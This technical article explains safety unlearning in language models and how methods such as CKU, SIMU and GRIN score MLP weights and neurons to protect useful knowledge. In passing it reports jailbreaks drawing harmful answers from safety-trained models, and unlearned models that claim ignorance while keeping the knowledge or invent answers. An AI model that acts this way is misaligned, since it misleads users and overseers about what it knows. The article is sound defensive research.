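# Protecting useful knowledge during safety unlearning: scoring MLP neurons and masking their gradients

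## Safety unlearning and the damage it does to useful knowledge

Safety unlearning is further training that makes a language model lose harmful knowledge, or at least lose the ability to express it. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It stores what it learns from its training text in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of that text covers weapons, fraud and other topics that developers do not want a chatbot to explain. Unlearning changes the weights to remove this knowledge, but the same weights also support grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge, so unlearning tends to remove more than developers intended. One of several ways researchers have tried to limit this loss is to identify the parts of the network that matter most for useful abilities and keep them from changing.

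### Refusing and not knowing

Chatbots refuse harmful requests mostly because of alignment training, in which developers train the model on human preferences or example answers. The harmful information can remain in the model's weights, and a jailbreak (a prompt or change of settings that gets around the refusal) can bring it out. Li, Shi and colleagues (*Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, 2025) measured how often this happens with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta safety-trained before release. Under a jailbreak called generation exploitation, the model answered 92% of harmful test prompts in a way that counted as harmful when it ran without its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and 19% when it ran with it.

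The case for unlearning as a defence is that a model cannot reveal what it does not know. Li and colleagues argue that further training on refusals can leave the harmful knowledge in place, and can also reduce general ability or introduce new falsehoods. They present unlearning as imperfect too. In their opening illustration, an unlearned model claims ignorance under a jailbreak but still offers some usable suggestions.

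Checking whether a model refuses questions is not enough to tell whether unlearning has removed the knowledge. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared nine unlearning methods on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology on which blind guessing scores about 25%. One method trained the model to answer "I don't know". The model often did so on open questions, but it still chose the right option at a high rate in the multiple-choice version, so it had lost little of the knowledge. Another method, RMU, scrambles the network's internal activity on the forbidden subject. RMU did remove knowledge by the same test, but the resulting model declined only 1.36% of open questions, slightly fewer than the 1.85% for the original model. It tended to make up answers instead, such as an invented description of Vioxx, a painkiller that was withdrawn from the market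 over heart risks.

### Forget sets, retain sets and gradient ascent

Unlearning requires a forget set, which holds examples of what the model should forget. Constrained Knowledge Unlearning (CKU), proposed by Li and colleagues, takes its forget set from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, and pairs the requests with harmful answers from an uncensored model. The retain set holds examples of what the model should still know or do after unlearning. Gu and colleagues define it as all the rest of the training data. Rerunning training on all of that data is impractical, so in practice researchers use a sample of harmless text instead. Some methods train on the retain set alongside the forget set, and others only test on it.

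Both kinds of training need a measure of how badly the model predicts an example. The usual one is the loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Its gradient, ∇L, lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Ordinary training moves the weights a small way against the gradient, so that the loss falls:

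θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Gradient ascent flips the sign and uses the loss on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η ∇L_forget(θ)

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) traces this method for language models to Joel Jang and colleagues in 2023. It changes nothing about training except the direction.

A toy model with a single weight w shows how gradient ascent behaves. Let p = 1/(1 + e^−w), and start at w = 2, where p is 0.881 and the loss, −ln p, is 0.127. The gradient is −(1 − p), or −0.119. With a learning rate of 1, which is far too high for a real model, one ascent step moves w to 1.881, p falls to 0.868 and the loss rises to 0.142. By the time p has dropped to 0.01, the gradient is −0.99, about eight times as steep, and a single step raises the loss from 4.61 to 5.59. Ascent speeds up as it succeeds and has no natural stopping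 point, whereas ordinary training slows down because the gradient fades as p nears 1. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the equivalent result for a full model in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*. The push against the unwanted token approaches a constant as its probability goes to zero, while the push in several gentler methods dies away.

### Why the damage spreads

Nothing in the ascent rule refers to the retain set. A first-order estimate gives the effect of one step on it:

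change in L_retain ≈ η Σ_k g_k r_k

The sum runs over all weights. For weight k, g_k is the gradient of the forget loss and r_k is the gradient of the retain loss. Where g_k and r_k have the same sign, changing weight k to worsen the harmful answer also worsens the useful one. Harmful instructions in good English use much of the same grammar and ordering of steps as a recipe, so there is little reason to expect these terms to be few or to cancel.

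The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) attributes collapse to this overlap, since the forget set is not isolated from the parameter regions that support unrelated capabilities. The survey adds that gradient ascent does not reverse training, because a model's final parameters depend on the whole path it took through training, and ascent from the end of that path does not retrace it.

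Gradient ascent quickly ruins a model if it is left to run. Yin and colleagues recorded this on a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through unlearning with another method. Its loss on the retain set reached the hundreds within roughly ten steps. A model that gave equal probability to each of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12 per token, so if the recorded figure is a per-token average, as is usual, the unlearned model had become far worse than random guessing. This test used fictional author biographies as the material to forget, not information about weapons, but the process that drives the loss up does not depend on the subject.

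Gu and colleagues studied how such damage affects a model's output. Models unlearned with gradient ascent and related methods gave extreme scores to a few rare or irrelevant tokens, and some printed repeated symbols. On multiple-choice questions where "I don't know" was always listed last, these models chose it very often, which could be mistaken for honest ignorance. But they kept choosing that option after the researchers replaced its text with a remark about the weather in California. When the options were in random order, the model unlearned with NPO, a milder method related to gradient ascent, chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance with five options.

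Practitioners already try to limit this damage. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) notes that ascent runs typically last only a few epochs (passes through the data) for this reason, and many methods add the retain loss to the objective. These measures help. When Li and colleagues tested GAM, an earlier unlearning defence, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average accuracy over five standard benchmarks fell by about one point, from 61.24% to 60.13%. That is far from a collapse, but a developer would still rather avoid it.

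Unlearning can change answers to unrelated questions even when the method includes a term for preserving other behaviour. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested four unlearning methods, two of which include such a term, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on OLMo-7B, an open research model. They targeted ten well-known concepts per model and compared answers before and after each epoch. As answers about the target drifted from the originals, so did answers to unrelated questions. They measured this drift with BLEU, which compares wording, so some of it may be a change of style rather than lost knowledge.

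Freezing weights is another way to limit the damage, because freezing weight k removes its term from the sum above, whatever the forget set contains. It is hard to choose which of several billion weights to freeze, and researchers who have tried began with one type of layer.

### What a neuron adds

Llama models are stacks of near-identical blocks. Each token position has a vector, 4,096 numbers long in Llama-2-7B, that passes up through the stack. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this vector, the residual stream, as a running sum to which each block's attention layer and then its MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer add their outputs. The attention layer moves information between positions, while the MLP layer processes each position separately.

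In current models the MLP layer has three weight matrices, which go by the names gate, up and down. In slightly different notation from that of Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, it computes:

MLP(x) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

The vector x is the layer's input, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^−z) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero.

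A neuron is one hidden unit of this layer. It has one row of the gate matrix, one row of the up matrix and one column of the down matrix. Applying the two rows to the input gives a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its down column by this number and adds the result to the running representation. For example, if the gate row gives 2 and the up row gives 0.5, then SiLU(2) is 1.76, the activation is 1.76 × 0.5 = 0.88, and the neuron adds 0.88 times its down column. If the gate row gave −4 instead, the activation would be about −0.04 and the neuron would add almost nothing. The layer's output is the sum of all its neurons' contributions.

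In Llama-2-7B, each of the three MLP matrices in a layer measures 4,096 by 11,008, according to *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024). Each layer therefore has 11,008 neurons with 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights each, or about 135 million MLP weights. The model's 32 layers contain 352,256 neurons and about 4.3 billion MLP weights, well over half of the model's total weights.

The literature does not always distinguish neurons from weights. Li and colleagues score every entry of a weight matrix and call each entry a neuron, but by the count above it is only one of a neuron's 12,288 weights. The distinction affects how many neurons can still change when part of a layer is frozen. Freezing 80% of the layer's weights leaves nearly every neuron partly trainable if the frozen weights are scattered through the matrices, whereas freezing 80% of its neurons leaves about 2,200 fully trainable and the other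 8,800 unchanged.

### Why researchers looked for facts in MLP layers

The idea that MLP layers store knowledge rests largely on two older studies. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied the simpler two-matrix layer used at the time. They interpreted each row of the first matrix as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the corresponding row of the second as a value that the layer adds when the key matches. To test this interpretation, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 fragments. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, most patterns were superficial, such as a shared last word. From about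 layer 10 up, more of them concerned meaning, such as text about television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each one into a prediction of the next token and checked it against the word that followed the key's top fragment. Agreement was close to zero through layer 10, then rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer. The layer blended their values, and in at least 68% of cases its top prediction differed from that of every individual value.

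In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for individual facts in BERT, an early model that fills in blanks. They used 27,738 facts in the style of "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly across many phrasings of the same fact, about four per fact, and called them knowledge neurons. Setting their activations to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen simply for being active cut it by only 1.5%. Facts of different types shared hardly any knowledge neurons, which raised hopes of changing one fact without affecting others. But a 29% cut leaves most of the probability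 intact, so these neurons did not store the whole fact.

Later work has kept this picture but complicated it. Hong and colleagues extend it to Llama by treating the gate and up matrices together as the keys. Avrahamy and colleagues point out that most neurons mix several unrelated concepts, which is a problem for any plan to sort neurons into useful and harmful ones. However, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B account almost completely for how the model matches verbs to subjects, so single neurons remain a workable unit of analysis, at least for grammar.

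CKU builds on the premise that most knowledge sits in the MLP layers. It first scores their weights on ordinary instruction-and-answer examples to estimate how much each weight matters to useful responses. It then freezes the top-scoring fraction of weights in each layer by setting their gradients to zero. It trains the remaining weights by gradient ascent on the harmful examples, with the aim of unlearning them without losing much other knowledge.

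## Scoring weights and neurons for useful knowledge

Before unlearning begins, CKU selects which MLP weights to freeze. The most direct way to test how much a weight matters is to set it to zero and measure how much the loss rises on some ordinary examples. For Llama-2-7B, that would take 4.3 billion runs over the examples, one for each MLP weight. CKU instead uses an estimate from network pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make models smaller, which covers every weight at once.

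### Estimating the effect of deleting a weight

Take one weight w and hold all the others fixed. If w changes by δ, a Taylor expansion gives the new loss:

L(w + δ) = L(w) + δg + ½δ²h + …

Here g is the gradient and h is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes as w changes. Deleting the weight means δ = −w. Dropping the curvature and everything after it leaves

change in loss from deletion ≈ −wg

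The SNIP score is the absolute value of this estimate, |wg|. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.4, deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.2, so its score is 0.2.

*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) used the same first-order expansion to choose which parts of image-recognition networks to remove. In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) derived the score differently. They multiplied each weight by a switch c, equal to 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is absent, then allowed values in between so that they could differentiate the loss with respect to c. With all switches at 1, the chain rule gives ∂L/∂c = w × ∂L/∂w, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) shows. One forward and one backward pass through the network give this value for every weight.

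The estimate assumes that the loss follows a straight line all the way to w = 0, which it rarely does. In the one-weight model of the previous section, w = 2 and the gradient is −0.119, so the estimated rise is 0.238. Setting w to 0 raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.693, a rise of 0.566. Including the curvature term brings the estimate to 0.448. Some older pruning scores use curvature, but Lee and colleagues note that the full matrix of curvatures is intractable to compute for a large network. A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so the error does harm only if it varies from weight to weight.

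Taking the absolute value also discards the direction of the effect. Lee and colleagues did this because they pruned networks before training, when the weights were still random and training could make use of a connection with a strong effect in either direction. CKU, however, applies the score to a trained model and blocks updates to the top-scoring weights. A weight that makes useful answers worse therefore gets the same protection as one that makes them better.

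Trained networks do contain such parts. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) from a translation model one at a time. Only eight of the 96 heads in the encoder's self-attention layers made a statistically significant difference when removed, and for four of them the translations improved. Protecting a part like this does little harm in CKU. Freezing it leaves the model no worse than before, but it takes a place that another weight could have had.

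### Averaging over the calibration set

CKU computes its scores on a calibration set D of prompts x and responses y. The loss on one example is −log p(y|x), so only the response counts as something to predict. For a weight matrix W, Li and colleagues define the score as

I(W) = average over D of |W ⊙ ∇L(x, y)|

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to W. The result is a matrix of the same shape as W, with one score for each entry. The calibration set is Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and machine-written responses.

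Lee and colleagues averaged the loss over a batch of examples and took the absolute value at the end. CKU takes the absolute value for each example and then averages, as Michel and colleagues did for attention heads. Michel and colleagues found this order crucial because large positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. If a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of +0.4 on one example and −0.4 on another, the products are +0.2 and −0.2. The average of their absolute values is 0.2, while the absolute value of their average is 0.

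To first order, deleting that weight would not change the average loss, so a score of 0 is a fair estimate of the average effect. But the deletion would make one answer more likely and the other less likely, and a developer who wants to preserve the model's behaviour cares about both changes. CKU's order is also preferable in a trained model because training ends near a point where the average gradient on the training data is close to zero for every weight. Otherwise, further training could still lower the loss. On similar data, taking the absolute value after averaging would therefore leave little but noise to rank. Lee and colleagues did not have this problem because they scored untrained networks.

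In a small worked example, two neurons each receive two inputs, so the weight matrix has two rows, (0.5, 0.1) and (−1.0, 3.0). The calibration set has two examples, A and B.

| Weight | Value | Gradient on A | Gradient on B | Average of absolute values | Absolute value of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, input 1 | 0.5 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Neuron 1, input 2 | 0.1 | −0.9 | +0.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
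| Neuron 2, input 1 | −1.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Neuron 2, input 2 | 3.0 | +0.02 | +0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The last weight, for instance, scores 3.0 × 0.02 = 0.06 on A and 3.0 × 0.08 = 0.24 on B, which average to 0.15. If half the weights are to be frozen, CKU's formula selects 0.5 and 3.0. Averaging the gradients first would select −1.0 and 3.0 instead, and the weight of 0.5 would go from the highest score to the lowest.

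CKU ranks scores within each layer, so it freezes the same share of every layer. A single ranking across the whole model could freeze nearly all of one layer and little of another just because gradients differ in scale between layers. Michel and colleagues ranked attention heads across a whole model, but first normalised the scores within each layer.

### Single weights or whole neurons

The CKU paper is ambiguous about whether it ranks single weights or whole neurons. Its formulas score and freeze single weights, which it calls neurons, but Li and colleagues also say that they aggregate the scores of individual neurons using the method of Michel and colleagues. This could refer to either of two parts of that method. One is averaging scores over examples, which is compatible with ranking single weights. The other is giving a whole unit of the network one score, by multiplying the unit's output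 by the gradient with respect to that output. For an MLP neuron with activation a, this would give |a × ∂L/∂a|, a single score for all of the neuron's weights.

An earlier study makes the single-weight reading more likely. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights behind refusals in Llama-2 chat models. They used the same formula, also followed Michel and colleagues in averaging over examples, and also called single matrix entries neurons. The instructions for their software, *alignment attribution code*, set the pruning type to "unstructured", which means the software picks entries one by one instead of removing complete rows or columns. Li and colleagues cite this study and take some of their test prompts from it, so they may well have adopted its use of "neuron" too. This evidence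 is circumstantial and does not establish what CKU's own code does.

In the example above, the two readings lead to different results. The scores add up to 0.27 for the first neuron and 0.25 for the second. Freezing one whole neuron would protect the weights 0.5 and 0.1 but leave the weight of 3.0 free to change, even though that weight has the second-highest score of the four.

It is also unclear from the paper whether CKU pools a layer's gate, up and down matrices into one ranking or ranks each matrix separately. Wei and colleagues ranked entries even more narrowly, within each matrix row. In the gate and up matrices, each row belongs to one neuron, so their rule selects the same share of every neuron's incoming weights, however important the neuron is. A ranking over the whole layer can select nearly all of one neuron's weights and hardly any of another's. Anyone reproducing CKU would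 need to settle both points from its code.

### Deletion and small moves

The SNIP score estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero, but unlearning changes many weights by small amounts. Lee and colleagues note that their score measures the response to a proportional change in a weight, while the ordinary gradient measures the response to an added amount.

The difference can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical example calculated from the formulas, one weight is 0.01 with a gradient of 2, and another is 1 with a gradient of 0.05.

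| | Weight 0.01, gradient 2 | Weight 1, gradient 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP score | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Change in loss from a step of 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

The second weight scores higher, so CKU would freeze it first. But changing the first weight by 0.01 does forty times as much damage as changing the second by the same amount. The first weight is so small that deleting it also changes it by only 0.01.

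CKU's training settings suggest that small changes to the weights are the relevant case. Li and colleagues train with a learning rate of 0.000004 for one pass over 520 harmful examples in batches of four, which makes 130 updates. Their optimiser, AdamW, rescales each update so that a weight moves by at most roughly the learning rate, however large its gradient. Over the whole run, a weight can move by about 0.0005, which is less than 3% of the way to zero for a weight of 0.02.

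When all weights take steps of similar size, the natural measure of risk is the size of the gradient on useful data, without the factor w. The SNIP score can still be useful, because a large gradient raises both measures and so the two rankings should overlap. Li and colleagues found that SNIP ranking works better than freezing weights at random. But they did not test a score based on the gradient alone, so their comparison doesn't show whether multiplying by the weight helps or hurts.

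### Other ways to score

The diagonal Fisher information comes closer to measuring the effect of small moves. For each weight, it is the average of the squared gradient over the examples:

F = average over D of g²

Squaring prevents cancellation, just as the absolute value does. In the comparison above, the weight of 0.01 has a Fisher score of 4 and the weight of 1 has a score of 0.0025, which reverses SNIP's ranking. Where the average gradient is near zero, the first-order effect of a small move δ vanishes and the loss rises by about ½δ²h, where h is the curvature. Researchers use the Fisher score F as a proxy for h because it takes less compute.

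*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this score in its unlearning method, FDCU. The method computes the score on harmless examples and limits how much the high-scoring weights can change. Because the Fisher score has no sign, FDCU pairs it with a second score, w × ∂ log p/∂w, computed on harmful answers. Since the loss is −log p, this second score equals −wg, the SNIP estimate without the absolute value. A positive value means that the weight helps to produce the answer, and a negative value means that the weight hinders it. FDCU differs from CKU in this second score as well as the first, so comparing the two methods cannot show which measure of usefulness is better.

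Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to find their knowledge neurons. This method improves on the straight-line estimate by averaging the slope at several points between zero and the actual value. With 20 steps on the one-weight model, it estimates a rise of about 0.55, compared with the true 0.566 and SNIP's 0.238. It also keeps the sign.

Each step requires a separate set of passes. Measuring the exact effect of deleting each neuron would require a separate run for every neuron, or about seven million forward and backward passes per example for Llama-2-7B. *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that scales a layer's whole activation vector up from zero, which would take about 640 passes per example for 32 layers. But the scores then add up to the effect of switching off the entire layer, and an individual score may not match the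 effect of switching off its neuron. Hou and colleagues also object that such methods usually trace one chosen word or phrase, such as a name or a telephone number, and miss the neurons behind the rest of the sentence. The same objection applies to scoring useful knowledge in general, because no single word contains all the useful knowledge in a good answer to an ordinary instruction.

Activation statistics do without gradients altogether. In the pruning score Wanda, which Wei and colleagues tested alongside SNIP, a weight's importance is its absolute value times the size of the input it receives:

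score = |w| × √(x₁² + x₂² + …)

The sum runs over token positions. A weight of 0.5 whose input is 3 at one position and 4 at another scores 0.5 × √(3² + 4²) = 2.5. Setting the weight to zero changes the layer's output by exactly this amount, measured as total length across positions. The score does not measure whether the rest of the network uses that output. Wei and colleagues counted only the positions in the response, and found in early experiments that SNIP performed slightly better. High activity alone is an even weaker guide, as Dai and colleagues found when they switched off highly active neurons.

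All these scores treat each weight or neuron as if the rest of the network stayed the same. A learned mask can take account of combinations. Hou and colleagues built their unlearning method, NeuMuter, around one. They attach an adjustable number between 0 and 1 to every neuron in the feed-forward layers and multiply the neuron's activation by it. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the mask, with three aims:

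- The loss on the text to forget should rise.
- Predictions on altered copies of that text should stay the same. To make the copies, another language model replaces some of the words, which keeps the grammar but loses the specifics.
- As few neurons as possible should have their output reduced.

The second aim is to spare universal neurons, the paper's term for neurons that support grammar and other general abilities. Training selects about 1% of feed-forward neurons. NeuMuter then keeps the mask on these selected neurons, which reduces their output without changing their weights or switching them off completely.

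Hou and colleagues tested NeuMuter on passages that GPT-Neo models had memorised. After a 1.3-billion-parameter model had unlearned 256 passages, its accuracy on text classification was 49.00%, about one percentage point below the original. On the 2.7-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent lowered a measure of dialogue quality by nearly 7%, while NeuMuter preserved the original score. The forgotten text was sometimes slightly easier to extract after NeuMuter than after other methods, which Hou and colleagues attribute to over-forgetting by gradient ascent.

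These results concern memorised passages, which may well be easier to isolate than knowledge of a harmful subject. NeuMuter also searches for neurons to suppress, whereas CKU searches for neurons to protect. One could reverse NeuMuter's training aims to learn a mask for useful abilities, but the one-in-a-hundred figure would not carry over, because general competence presumably depends on many more neurons than a specific passage does.

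| Score | Unit | Work | Sign | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, as in CKU | weight | one forward and one backward pass per example | lost | prompts with good responses |
| Diagonal Fisher | weight | the same | lost | prompts with good responses |
| Integrated gradients | neuron | about 20 forward and backward passes per layer and example | kept | prompts with a known target word or phrase |
| Wanda | weight | one forward pass per example | lost | text, with no need for a loss |
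| NeuMuter's mask | neuron | a training run | fixed by the training aims | text to forget and altered copies of it |

SNIP and Fisher scores take little time to compute. Wei and colleagues report that a typical experiment with scored weights on the seven-billion-parameter model takes about 0.2 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. Memory is a bigger constraint, since scores for all MLP weights of Llama-2-7B take up about 17 gigabytes at four bytes each, while one score per neuron would fit in less than two megabytes. Both methods also need a separate gradient for each example, because averaging gradients over a batch can cancel positive and negative values.

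In theory, the Fisher score suits CKU better than SNIP does, because it estimates sensitivity to the kind of change that unlearning makes. Its advantage in practice has not yet been shown.

### What the calibration set counts as useful

Every score in the table measures usefulness only on the data used to compute it. Lee and colleagues point out that the dataset and the loss together define the task, so the score identifies the connections that matter for that task. If the calibration set contains only English instructions, a weight that matters only for Hungarian has little effect on the loss and gets a low score. CKU then lets unlearning change that weight, which may damage the model's Hungarian without a visible drop in performance on the calibration data.

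The samples used for scoring are often small. Wei and colleagues scored usefulness on 128 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, which had 45,874 pairs after filtering. At the dataset's average length of about 118 tokens, that is about 15,000 tokens to score several billion weights. Li and colleagues do not state how many Alpaca examples they used, but they report a random seed for the scoring step, which suggests a random sample.

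Averaging also protects skills that come up often, such as grammar, better than rare facts. A weight that scores 1.0 on one example in 128 and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.0078. It ranks below a weight that scores 0.01 on every example, even though the first may be essential to an answer and the second has barely any effect on any of them. Freezing a large share of each layer reduces this problem, because a weight then only has to stay out of the bottom of the ranking to be protected.

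Answer length can also affect the scores. The loss −log p(y|x) sums over all tokens of the response, so longer answers tend to produce larger gradients and contribute more to the scores. Many training programs divide the loss by the number of tokens, which changes this weighting and could change the ranking.

Some evidence suggests that importance carries over from one dataset to another. Michel and colleagues repeated their experiment of removing single attention heads on a second test set from a different domain, for both the translation model and BERT. The effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most on one tended to matter most on the other. But the task stayed the same for each model, and an attention head is far larger than a weight, so the weights important for Alpaca's instructions may not be the ones needed for programming or medical questions.

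Harmful material in the calibration set causes the opposite problem, because the method then protects the weights behind it. Wei and colleagues removed safety-related pairs from their Alpaca data by searching for sensitive phrases. Li and colleagues mention no such filter. They suspect that jailbreaks still sometimes succeed because some harmful content survives in the knowledge that CKU retains. They suggest, but did not test, a calibration set that covers a broader range of knowledge and puts less emphasis on harmful content. Even a clean set would not fully solve the problem, because a weight can matter for both harmless and harmful answers, and a score computed only on harmless examples cannot be used to distinguish such a weight from one that matters only for useful answers.

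## Telling useful neurons from harmful ones

Because CKU scores weights only on harmless examples, it can also protect weights that support harmful answers. Several other methods therefore use the forget set to choose which weights may change.

### Four kinds of neuron

A neuron can matter for useful answers, for harmful answers, for both or for neither.

| The neuron matters for | Score on useful data | Score on harmful data | What unlearning should do | What CKU does |
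|---|---|---|---|---|
| useful answers only | high | low | freeze it | freezes it |
| harmful answers only | low | high | change it | usually trains it |
| both | high | high | no safe choice | freezes it |
| neither | low | low | either | usually trains it |

CKU's score cannot distinguish purely useful neurons from shared ones, or purely harmful neurons from idle ones. The second confusion does no harm when CKU freezes only a small share of a layer, because both harmful and idle neurons can still change. If CKU freezes most of the layer, tiny differences between low scores determine which neurons stay trainable.

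Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, score neurons on the forget set alone, the reverse of CKU's approach. They raise each MLP neuron's activation from zero to its normal value β in m steps, much as Dai and colleagues did for knowledge neurons, and add up the gradients:

Att = (1/m) × sum over steps and examples of β × ∂L/∂a

Here a is the activation at each step. SIMU counts a neuron as critical if its score exceeds a fraction t of the highest score in its layer. If the highest score is 10 and t is 0.2, every neuron above 2 is critical. A single very high score can therefore reduce the number of neurons selected in its layer. The printed formula seems to have a sign error. It differentiates the loss, so a neuron that helps produce the answer would get a negative score and never count as critical. DEPN, the earlier method that SIMU extends, uses the gradient of the probability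 instead.

SIMU trains only the attention layers and the critical neurons' columns of the down matrix. Its training objective raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, but the retain set isn't used to choose the neurons. A neuron that contributes to both harmful and useful answers therefore counts as critical and can be changed.

Agarwal and colleagues compared SIMU with the same training applied to all weights. One of their tests was TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, some of whom the model must forget. With Llama-2-7B, exact-match accuracy on questions about the authors to keep was 85.75% before unlearning, and fell to 78.00% with SIMU and 72.25% without the mask. But the masked model still answered 20% of the questions about forgotten authors, compared with 10.25% without the mask. On the smaller OLMo-1B, the mask instead led to more forgetting and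 slightly less retention.

The clearest gain came on LUME, a benchmark of stories, fake personal details and real documents. The Llama model's score for retained knowledge was 0.71 with the mask and 0.62 without, and its score for forgotten knowledge was zero either way. Training without the mask updated every weight, so part of the gain may come simply from changing fewer weights.

### Dividing one score by the other

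A neuron's score on harmful data can be high just because the neuron is busy on all text. Dividing by its score on useful data corrects for this. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used such a ratio in a method called selective pruning:

score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Importance is usually the neuron's average absolute activation, so a neuron that averages 0.6 on program code and 0.2 on general text scores about 3. The method requires no gradients or training. It deletes the top-scoring 2% of neurons by setting their weights to zero, recomputes the scores and repeats. Pochinkov and Schoots recompute the scores because other parts of a model sometimes take over the function of a deleted part.

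Most tests of the method used programming as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. In OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, cutting accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by about 20%. A milder setting cut code accuracy by 35% and general text accuracy by 5%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages worked less well. This is a bad sign for safety unlearning, where the harmful knowledge is often a narrow part of a useful subject, such as the hazardous part of biology.

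The type of model also mattered. Pochinkov and Schoots measured the largest gap between the drop on code and the drop on general text. In OPT-1.3B, the gap was 59.6 percentage points when they pruned MLP neurons and 28.4 when they pruned attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, the two gaps were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. They suggest the models differ because OPT was trained with dropout and Pythia was not. Dropout switches off random units during training, which may push neurons to specialise.

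The method also worked on toxic language in Llama-2-7B. Deleting 0.5% of MLP neurons and 0.5% of attention neurons reduced the share of toxic comments from 1.5% to zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. This is a weak test, though, because so few comments were toxic to begin with. Pochinkov and Schoots also did not check whether retraining would restore the deleted abilities.

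A more recent method, GRIN, applies a ratio to single weights and uses it to choose which ones to train. Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, define it as

score = |g_forget| / (|g_retain| + ε)

where g_forget and g_retain are the weight's loss gradients on the two sets. GRIN trains the highest-scoring weights and freezes the rest. Unlike SNIP, the score does not multiply by the weight itself, which suits the small changes that unlearning makes.

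The ratio can be unreliable when both gradients are small, because a negligible effect divided by an even smaller one can give a high score. GRIN sets ε to the 5th percentile of the retain gradients, which mainly limits the scores of weights whose retain gradients are in the bottom few percent. GRIN also takes the absolute value only after combining the gradients from a whole dataset, and in a trained model the combined gradient can be mostly noise.

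Anjarlekar and Pombra are concerned instead that small gradients after training slow unlearning, so they add random noise to the selected weights before unlearning starts. They tested the ratio with and without this step on a Llama-2-7B model trained on TOFU. The figures below give the percentage of key facts that the model still got right. General facts are common knowledge that belongs to neither set.

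| Weights trained | Authors to forget | Authors to keep | General facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 94.8 | 95.6 | 90.1 |
| all | 2.7 | 87.0 | 88.1 |
| a random selection | 2.7 | 86.6 | 85.6 |
| highest ratios | 1.6 | 93.3 | 85.6 |
| highest ratios, with noise | 1.5 | 93.3 | 87.0 |

Selecting weights by the ratio gave clearly better results on the authors to keep than selecting them at random. On general facts, it did no better than random selection and slightly worse than training all weights. The retain gradient measures usefulness on the retain set, and its protection apparently didn't extend much further.

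The ratio added even less on WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity counterpart of WMDP-Bio. Anjarlekar and Pombra used NPO to unlearn this material from Zephyr-7B-Beta, an open chat model. Training all weights lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 45% to 28.2% and left MMLU at 57.1%. Training only the weights with the highest ratios gave almost the same result, 28.0% and 57.0%. The full method, which adds noise, reached 26.0% and 57.7%, but adding noise to all weights without using the ratio also helped, giving 27.5% and 57.4%. There is therefore little sign, on the benchmark closest to safety unlearning, that the ratio alone found better weights to train. Low accuracy also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge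 rather than remove it.
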